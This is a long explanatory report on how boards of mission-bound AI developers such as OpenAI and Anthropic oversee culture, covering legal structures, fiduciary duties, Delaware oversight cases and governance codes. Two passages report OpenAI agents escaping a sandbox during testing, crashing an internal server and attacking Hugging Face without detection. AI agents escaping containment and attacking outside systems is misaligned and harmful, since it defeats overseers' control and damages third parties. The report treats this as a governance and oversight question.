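# How boards of mission-bound AI developers oversee culture and conduct

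## The companies, their mandates and what culture means

Boards oversee culture by finding out how people in a company actually behave and correcting conduct that departs from what the company stands for. Every large company faces some version of this problem, but it takes an unusual form at a few developers of advanced AI, whose founding documents commit them to a mission that directors must pursue or at least weigh against profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a mission to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors at both companies are therefore responsible for the company's conduct as well as its earnings.

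### What a board does and does not do

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, though he returned within days. The board also approves the strategy, the accounts and the largest transactions, and decides how much risk the company may take. Committees of three or four directors do much of the detailed work. Some directors are also executives of the company, while independent directors hold no job there.

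Boards delegate the running of a company to management. Directors don't start training runs or sit in the meeting where a team concludes that a strange test result is probably a bug. They check on the work at intervals, mostly through papers and presentations that management has prepared.

### Three legal forms

In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business, elect the directors and expect them to act for shareholders' benefit. The board can still spend heavily on safety, and often has a commercial reason to, since a disaster hurts the share price. It has a weaker case for an expensive precaution that will never earn shareholders a return. Google DeepMind, as part of Google, and Meta both have this structure.

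A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders and can raise capital and list on a stock exchange like any other company, but it differs in what its directors must weigh. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, names three things to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. The word "balance" is loose enough to let directors put safety ahead of profit in a given decision, but it gives them little help in deciding when they must. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even where that hurts near-term shareholder value.

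A nonprofit has no owners. Any surplus goes back into its purpose, and its directors owe their loyalty to that purpose. Because there are no shareholders to complain if money is misused, American states leave much of the enforcement to their attorneys general. That is why former OpenAI employees and several charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, as Fortune (2025) reported. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares in itself, which makes it harder to raise money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in the same report that fundraising might be easier for a "fully normal company".

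### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to release the business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after protests, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. OpenAI reached a compromise in October 2025, with conditions set out in a memorandum with California's attorney general and a statement by Delaware's (together, the restructuring agreements). In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to give safety priority.

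Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the PBC that develops and sells the models. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). It holds a minority of the equity, and its control comes from special voting rights. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. According to Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene, the voting rights come from a Class N share that would leave the Foundation in charge of the board even if it sold its whole stake. She wants the federal securities regulator to look into it (Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). This may soon matter to public investors, because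 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, without settling on a date (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Mostly the same people sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners critical of the company, lists 11 Foundation directors as of November 2026, nine of whom also served on the Group's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that oversees safety and can delay or halt a release, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, while the campaigners call it a structural conflict of interest. Both arguments have merit, because the overlap gives directors a view of the whole company but also makes nine of the 11 responsible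 for the Group's commercial results.

Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit parent. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share was scheduled to grow to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It reached that majority when Vas Narasimhan took the seventh seat on the board, as Anthropic announced.

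Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Just before the offering closed, the company was to issue a single share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of the prospectus left control with the Trust and that a later amendment added the founders' share. Four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary vote, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* explains.

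The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but that majority depends on one seat it can't fill alone. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (Head Topics) reports that the Trust elects three directors outright, other shareholders elect three, and the seventh needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. After reading the whole prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left.

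### Other developers, and xAI's change of status

Few other developers have taken on a mandate of this kind, and one has dropped it. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, a month later. According to The Decoder, its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required a yearly public report on it.

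xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records that CNBC found and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised. The Future of Life Institute gives the same date and adds that xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation as late as May 2025. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, about 15 months after it happened.

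| Developer | Legal form | Purpose beyond profit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Standard for-profit from March 2023; benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024 | Material positive impact on society and the environment, until May 2024 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit research institute, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014 | AI research for the common good |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud (for comparison) | For-profit companies | None in their legal form |

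The xAI case suggests that a benefit mandate lasts only as long as someone with power over the charter wants to keep it. OpenAI could not drop its nonprofit as quietly, because two attorneys general had a say in the decision.

### What culture means

A company's legal form determines what its directors should aim at, but it does much less to explain what an engineer does late in the evening before a launch. Organisational culture explains that better. It consists of the shared assumptions and habits that determine how people in a company act, regardless of its written values.

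The standard account of culture comes from Edgar Schein, who taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management. His Sloan Management Review article, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to survive in its environment and hold together. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the right way to perceive, think and feel. On this definition, an announcement cannot create a culture, because people learn it from what has worked for them.

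Schein separated three levels of culture. Visible practices, which he called artifacts, are whatever a visitor could see or hear, such as offices, meetings, documents and people's behaviour. Stated values are the principles people give as reasons for their behaviour. Underlying assumptions, which actually steer behaviour, are beliefs so familiar that members no longer notice them. He thought one sign of an assumption is that people refuse to discuss it, or treat anyone who raises it as ignorant or mad.

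A director who has read the company's charter and list of values has seen only the surface of its culture. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) classes both as artifacts, which are easy to observe but hard to decipher. He gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which promised consensus and teamwork in its "HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

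At a hypothetical AI laboratory, a new rule allows anyone on the staff to stop a launch. The visible practice is a page in the handbook and a button in the release software, and the stated value is that safety comes before speed. Nobody can tell what the underlying assumption is until they see how the company responds when someone presses the button.

Suppose a company's rules let engineers stop a launch, and one does so two days before a release because she cannexplain the result of a test for dangerous behaviour. In one version, management holds the launch, the result turns out to be a fault in the test, and the head of product publicly thanks her anyway. Her colleagues learn that they can stop a launch without being punished, even if they turn out to be wrong. In another version, a vice-president overrides her within the hour. Nobody reprimands her, but she is missing from the next launch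 meeting, her bonus is low, and her colleagues talk about it. The next engineer with a strange result decides to wait for more data. A year later, new staff hear that the rule exists but that people don't really use it.

Schein's theory also explains why the second outcome would be hard to undo. People drop a habit that solves a problem once it visibly stops working, but a habit that protects them from something unpleasant can last indefinitely because they never test whether the threat is still there. Staff who never stop a launch will not find out that new management would have supported them if they had. The board reads in its papers that nobody used the rule this year, which is equally consistent with every launch being sound and with nobody daring to stop one.

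Schein expected very young companies, and those with a high turnover of senior people, to have weak cultures, because their members have been through too little together. He also expected different functions and occupations to have separate cultures, so an AI developer's researchers and sales staff may hold quite different assumptions about how much a delay matters. He judged a culture by whether its content fitted the problems the group faced, not by its strength. Founders supply most of the early assumptions, but only as proposals that the group then tries out. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a stated value, which would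 become an assumption if staff saw the company accept expensive delays and stick to them.

### Why culture is a matter for the board

Сизов (2026) notes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, but much can go wrong before then. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nobody detected the escape as it happened. Staff decide how tightly to seal a sandbox and how closely to watch it in the course of ordinary work, without directors present. The volume of such work is also growing. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in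 September 2026, and how carefully a person reads that code before accepting it is largely a matter of habit.

Staff make these choices under commercial pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that competition, senior departures and very fast growth could pull it away from its mission and undermine its culture, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* in the Greek outlet newmoney.

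Personal wealth may also influence conduct. The listing made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Each founder holds roughly 240 million shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares. None of this proves that anyone has traded safety for money. But an employee who delays a launch may also delay financial gains for herself and her colleagues, and a board would be unwise to assume that employees never think about this.

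The directors' main difficulty is that they are part-time and badly placed to see any of it. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of another company, Sierra, and Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain questioned how much a handful of part-time directors on the SSC could realistically do, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The coalition opposes OpenAI's restructuring, but its concern applies to most boards.

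Directors also depend on management for most of what they know. Executives write the board papers, pick the measures and decide who presents. This would be a problem even if every executive were candid because, according to Schein, managers cannot report assumptions they have stopped noticing. He thought uncovering them took both an insider who holds them and an outsider who asks the right questions. A director can be the outsider but seldom meets insiders without a manager present.

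Insiders occasionally write to the board directly, without going through management. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an AI safety company, sent a letter to OpenAI's directors, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. They warned that developers could lose the ability to observe how their models reason, and they asked for safety checks by bodies independent of the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully agreed with their recommendations.

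## Establish what directors owe and to whom

Whether OpenAI's directors had to do anything about the researchers' letter depends on their fiduciary duties, which are their legal obligations of care and loyalty. OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets those duties, which differ between a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation (PBC).

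### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, questioning the people who wrote them and taking expert advice where they need it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly for the company's benefit rather than their own. A director who votes for a contract with his brother's firm has a loyalty problem even if he has read the whole contract.

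Delaware courts rarely overrule a board on the merits. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. They cannot do this for disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders usually have to prove one of those to collect damages from a director.

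Directors of an ordinary company can be generous to staff, customers or the public if they can connect the generosity to the company's long-run value, but they run into legal trouble when they disclaim that connection. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's founders had meant to protect the classified advertising site's culture of public service from a future owner who cared more about profit. The court held that because the founders had chosen a for-profit company, they could not defend a policy that openly set aside the company's economic value.

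### What nonprofit directors owe

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that nonprofit directors owe the same care and loyalty to the charity's purposes. Some lawyers call fidelity to the purpose a third duty, the duty of obedience, and others treat it as part of loyalty. Either way, the directors of a charity that exists to run a hospital cannot spend its money on opera instead, even if they think that would be a better use of it.

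Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two OpenAI restructuring agreements, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public who are meant to benefit. They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

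Money still matters to these directors because the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, which Not For Private Gain (2026) values at close to $200 billion, pays for its grants. They may therefore care about the share price because of what the shares can fund, but as Foundation directors they owe nothing to the other shareholders.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so the same person can owe different duties in each role. The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties they owe each board. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. This is a fair request, since the chief compliance officer works for the company that the Foundation oversees.

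### How PBC directors balance

Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the source of the three-way balance in Anthropic's prospectus, requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. It doesn't rank the three or set a formula or minimum weight for any of them. A director meets this duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Few decisions by a competent board would fail that test.

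The rest of the section protects directors further. They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance properly, so the company can excuse her from damages. Owning shares does not normally create a conflict. For example, a founder on Anthropic's board with about $20 billion in stock would usually count as disinterested in a vote on delaying a launch.

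On its website, OpenAI describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider everyone with a stake in it. Delaware law is less strict than this description. Before the restructuring, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the statute lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even when a nonprofit has picked the directors. Both had signed a letter opposing OpenAI's original plan, but their reading of the statute is the usual one.

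The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must serve the trust's purpose, which Anthropic describes as the same as the company's. But the directors they elect owe the same duties as every other director, so they can't ignore shareholders.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

Dorff and Whitmer argued that the mission would keep its priority only if OpenAI wrote that priority into the new company's certificate. Under the old structure, OpenAI had explicitly told investors in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, and that the company might never make one.

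The attorneys general preserved part of this. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which allows a certificate to depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company. On every other subject, the directors balance the mission with the interests of stockholders and others, as directors of any PBC do.

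This rule is much stronger than section 365. An Anthropic director may put safety ahead of profit, while an OpenAI Group director dealing with a safety issue must not consider profit at all. But the rule applies only once somebody has decided that something is a safety issue, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI decides that.

The clause in the restructuring agreements covers everything that SSC members do in that role, along with the Group board's own decisions on safety and security. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain regrets that the clause does not expressly extend to other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Its 2026 update adds that OpenAI has never said publicly how it interprets the phrase. OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the Group's safety decisions nor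 the September 2024 board resolution that gives it wider powers.

Releasing a model that can break into computer systems is plainly a safety issue. It is less clear whether the budget for monitoring staff is one, or a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The coalition has also asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Depending on how broadly the term is read, it could cover most of what an AI developer does or little beyond the final decision to release. Labeling a decision commercial also means deciding that shareholders' financial interests count. The board would do well to define the categories itself, in writing, before it faces a hard case with a launch date already set.

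Directors can also arrive at a commercially favorable decision by reasoning from the mission. The Group must carry out its mission according to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate, and one of those principles is technical leadership. A director could argue that delaying a release would let a less careful rival get ahead and leave humanity worse off. That may be true in a particular case, but the argument would justify releasing almost anything, so the SSC should expect evidence about the actual rival.

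But the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is missing from the Group's certificate, and would have to be there to bind the company legally.

### Did OpenAI delete "safely" from its mission?

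The effect of a clause that makes directors consider only the mission depends heavily on what the mission is. In February 2026 a scholar of nonprofit accountability wrote in The Conversation that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission. The word appeared in OpenAI's annual filings with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 2022 and 2023, but not in the filing for 2024. OpenAI had also dropped a phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The scholar concluded that OpenAI was putting profit above safety, and that the public would struggle to hold its boards to a goal their mission doesn't mention.

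Not For Private Gain opposes the restructuring but rates OpenAI as compliant with its commitment to keep the mission unchanged. Both claims are correct because they concern different documents.

| Document | Wording of the purpose |
|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | To fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which will benefit the public |
| Registration with California, 2017 | To advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, and help the world build safe AI |
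| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; the next sentence promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
| Tax filings for 2022 and 2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| Investor agreement, 2023 | To ensure that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity |
| Certificate, as quoted in April 2025 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
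| Tax filing for 2024, which OpenAI made in late 2025 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

A nonprofit's certificate fixes its purpose in law. OpenAI's original certificate, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), did not contain the word "safely". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the purpose from the current certificate months before OpenAI filed its 2024 tax form, and OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in its Charter since 2018. On the tax form, filed in 2025, OpenAI replaced a looser summary of its purpose with this standard wording. It had edited the summary before. The software developer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that the 2018 version dropped a promise to share plans openly and the 2020 version cut the words "as a whole".

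OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general in May 2025 that the new PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, and the restructuring agreements later made this a condition. The Delaware Department of Justice's description of that mission includes the words "through the safe development and distribution of such technology", so at least one of the officials who can enforce the mission interprets it as including safety. That interpretation seems right, since AGI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity, but the word "safely" in the mission itself would have made it harder to dispute.

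The wording on the tax form has little legal weight, but it states a value and OpenAI chose to change it, so a director who cares about culture might ask who changed it and why. The restructuring did more to weaken the mission's legal position, because it left the mission's wording unchanged but ended the mission's precedence over profit on everything except safety and security.

### A three-month delay

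An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A developer worth $1 trillion has a new model ready for release, but some of its staff want three more months of testing to reduce the risk of a disaster. The delay would permanently cost the company $10 billion in revenue, all of it assumed to be profit for simplicity. The staff's best guess is that waiting would lower the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, but their estimates range from 0.02 to 2 points. The disaster would wipe out the company and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else.

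Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. On the best guess, the delay costs them $10 billion and saves them 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. It saves everyone else 0.2% of $20 trillion, or $40 billion. The delay is therefore worth it for the world but not for shareholders. On the highest estimate, it saves shareholders $20 billion, so it is worth it even for them. On the lowest, it saves shareholders and everyone else only about $4 billion combined, which is less than it costs.

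The directors of an ordinary company may delay a release or, if it is lawful, go ahead with it. If they justified a delay by relying on the higher estimates, or by pointing to lawsuits, reputation and the likelihood of stricter regulation, a court would almost certainly not intervene. Their legal position would be weak if they recorded in the minutes that the delay was bad for shareholders and that they had chosen it for humanity's sake.

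The directors of a PBC such as Anthropic may write exactly that. They must consider the $10 billion, the people at risk and the company's stated public benefit, but the law lets them decide how much weight to give each. Section 365 would protect a board that waited because of the $40 billion and would equally protect one that decided the estimates were too uncertain to justify so large a sacrifice. The board does have to be informed, which here means seeing the whole range of estimates as well as the one management prefers.

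On a safety issue, OpenAI Group's directors must not count the $10 billion as a loss to shareholders. On the best guess, they should delay unless waiting harms humanity in some other way. They should count possible harms such as patients waiting three months longer for a useful medical tool or a careless rival filling the gap. If someone argues that the lost revenue would have paid for safety research, a court could reasonably suspect that the argument disguises the shareholders' interest.

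The directors of a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation must choose whatever best serves its mission, and lost revenue matters only if it leaves the charity less able to pursue that mission. The SSC can require a delay even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter has testified that the SSC formally requested delays twice. But the Foundation has a financial reason to hurry, because it holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases.

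### Are PBC duties too vague to bind?

If section 365 protects the PBC board whether it delays or releases, the duty may add little, as many scholars suspect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out their case. The people whom a PBC is supposed to consider cannot sue it. Only shareholders with a sizeable stake can enforce the balancing duty, and courts will defer heavily to the directors. There has been very little public litigation of this kind. Some scholars go further and call the form almost redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider other people's interests.

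The PBC balancing duty is not entirely redundant, as the Craigslist case shows. A PBC's directors can admit that they are accepting a loss for the public's sake, without inventing a benefit to shareholders. This allows more honest board minutes and helps a chair who has to explain a $10 billion decision to angry investors. The duty also affects how boards decide, because directors who never considered the people affected would struggle to show that they were informed. A certificate of incorporation can go beyond section 365 by putting the mission first for some decisions, as OpenAI Group's does, or by making a failure to balance interests a breach of the duty of loyalty.

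But these answers mostly help directors who already want to put the mission first. The balancing duty alone will rarely compel other directors to do so. At a company like Anthropic, the directors' character and who appoints them will therefore matter more than the text of the statute.

The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that stronger duties would probably not be enough, because the main commercial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold large interests in future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, its directors owed their loyalty to the mission and not to any shareholder. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

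### The duty of oversight

Balancing applies to decisions that reach the board, but much of a company's misconduct never does. Delaware law addresses such misconduct through the duty of oversight, which courts developed in a series of cases about companies that broke the law while their directors weren't paying attention.

In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health care company for failing to notice that its staff had made arrangements with doctors that broke federal rules on payments for referrals. The company had pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. The Court of Chancery thought the claim weak and approved a settlement that required no money from the directors, but it used the case to state a new rule. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting to the board on its compliance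 with the law. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so, such as making no attempt at all. The judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

**Stone v. Ritter (2006).** Staff at AmSouth, a bank, failed to report suspicious transactions as anti-money-laundering law required, and the bank paid $50 million. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors because the bank had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board. The court adopted the Caremark rule in the form it still has, under which directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. It also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so a company cannot excuse its directors from damages for a breach.

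In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had carried listeria and killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about what managers had to report. The directors argued that the company had manuals and government inspections, but the court required the board itself to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

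**Boeing (2021).** Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints, and that management told directors about safety only when it chose to. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board treated the problem largely as one of public relations and did not seriously question whether the aircraft should keep flying. The Court of Chancery found these allegations sufficient to support claims that the board lacked a reporting system and that it ignored a warning. The defendants later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

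In *McDonald's* (2023), shareholders accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of committing some himself. The Court of Chancery held for the first time that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight within their own area of responsibility. It later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded by working with management on new policies and training and by firing the chief executive over a relationship with an employee. The court did not require the response to succeed. The claim against the executive then failed too, because the shareholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether the company should sue him.

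Most claims fail at the first hearing. Those against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing survived, and both settled before trial. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, and running a poor system honestly doesn't qualify. They must plead specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely mainly on minutes and board papers. In March 2025 Delaware further narrowed their right to inspect company records. They must usually also show that at least half the board could not judge fairly whether the company should sue. A rare oversight trial began in July 2025 over claims that Meta's directors had let the company violate a federal privacy order, but the defendants settled on the second day, before the court had ruled on whether they had breached their duty.

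In the successful claims, the board minutes recorded unusually little. A board can therefore protect itself in court with a committee, a standing agenda item and extensive records, whether or not those records describe the company accurately.

### Does the duty reach culture?

The duty of oversight mostly covers breaches of law. In the *Citigroup* case of 2009, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because companies exist to take business risks. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached thousands of customers. Shareholders said the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge noted that oversight claims had historically involved violations of law, found none here, and left open whether the duty might reach further.

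The McDonald's case comes closest to being about culture. The complaint described a party atmosphere at headquarters, with heavy drinking and executives who joined in, and the court accepted that a pattern of harassment could be a warning sign that directors had to act on. But harassment is illegal, and shareholders would have had a much weaker case if people at headquarters had merely been timid and dishonest about bad news.

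For an AI developer, the reach of the duty therefore depends on how much of its safety work the law regulates, and that is changing. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 partly to comply with that law. Habitually skipping the framework's checks is now a legal matter, and directors who knew about it and did nothing could face an oversight claim. The coalition calls the document a watered-down version of OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The older policy covers models in internal use, while the newer one largely covers models that OpenAI has released, so carelessness with a model still in testing may violate the older policy without violating SB 53.

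OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. The company's responders had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026 and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. A shareholder who sued over this could hardly claim that OpenAI had no oversight system, because the SSC exists and has delayed releases. They would have to show that directors knew of the earlier trouble and consciously ignored it, or that OpenAI had no real arrangement for telling them. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the SSC before the attack. If nobody did, the directors' ignorance would help them against a claim of bad faith, but it would also suggest that staff did not think the board needed to hear about a series of escapes.

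## Learn what governance codes ask of boards on culture

Delaware law requires little of directors whose company has a bad culture but breaks no laws. Governance codes set higher standards but are less binding. A governance code is a set of standards for boards that a regulator, stock exchange or professional body publishes and companies report against. No national code binds OpenAI or Anthropic, so their directors can use these codes only as models. A voluntary European code for AI developers, which both companies have signed, comes closest to an exception because it includes a short passage on risk culture.

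### How "comply or explain" works

The UK Corporate Governance Code is probably the best-known code of this kind. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors and company reporting in Britain, last revised it in January 2024. The Code contains broad Principles, which listed companies must apply, and more specific Provisions. A company may depart from a Provision if its annual report explains why. This is known as "comply or explain".

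For example, the Code recommends that a chair leave within nine years of joining the board, but a company can keep its chair for a tenth year if it explains why. According to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), a good explanation gives the background and the reasons, describes the risks and what the company is doing about them, and states when the company will comply. The FRC reviews the quality of reporting in 100 companies' annual reports each year, but it expects investors to decide whether an explanation is good enough and to press the directors if it isn't.

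This works best where shareholders can replace the board and want roughly what the code's drafters wanted. A mission-bound AI developer may not meet either condition. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders. Outside investors may also welcome the news that a company skipped a safety practice to release a model sooner.

### Which codes bind an AI developer

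The UK Code covers commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds with a London listing, wherever they are incorporated. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq and OpenAI's are not yet publicly traded, so the Code covers neither company. Nasdaq requires a code of conduct for directors, officers and employees but has no equivalent rule on monitoring culture.

A British subsidiary could fall under a lighter rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies* explains that private companies above a certain size, including those with more than 2,000 employees, must describe their governance arrangements each year. They can use the Wates Principles, a short code for large private companies, as a framework. An AI developer based in San Francisco might therefore have to publish a governance statement for a large enough London subsidiary,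 but not for the parent company.

Even where a code applies, it adds to directors' legal duties without changing them. The FRC stated in the 2018 edition of the UK Code that the Code did not override the duties in Britain's Companies Act.

### The UK Code on culture

Principle B makes the board responsible for establishing the company's purpose, values and strategy, and for satisfying itself that the culture is aligned with them. Directors must also act with integrity, lead by example and promote the culture they want. Under Provision 2, the board should assess and monitor culture. The 2024 revision added that the board should assess how the desired culture has been embedded, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. If policies or behaviour don't fit the company's purpose, values and strategy, the board should seek assurance that management has taken corrective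 action, and the annual report should describe what the board did.

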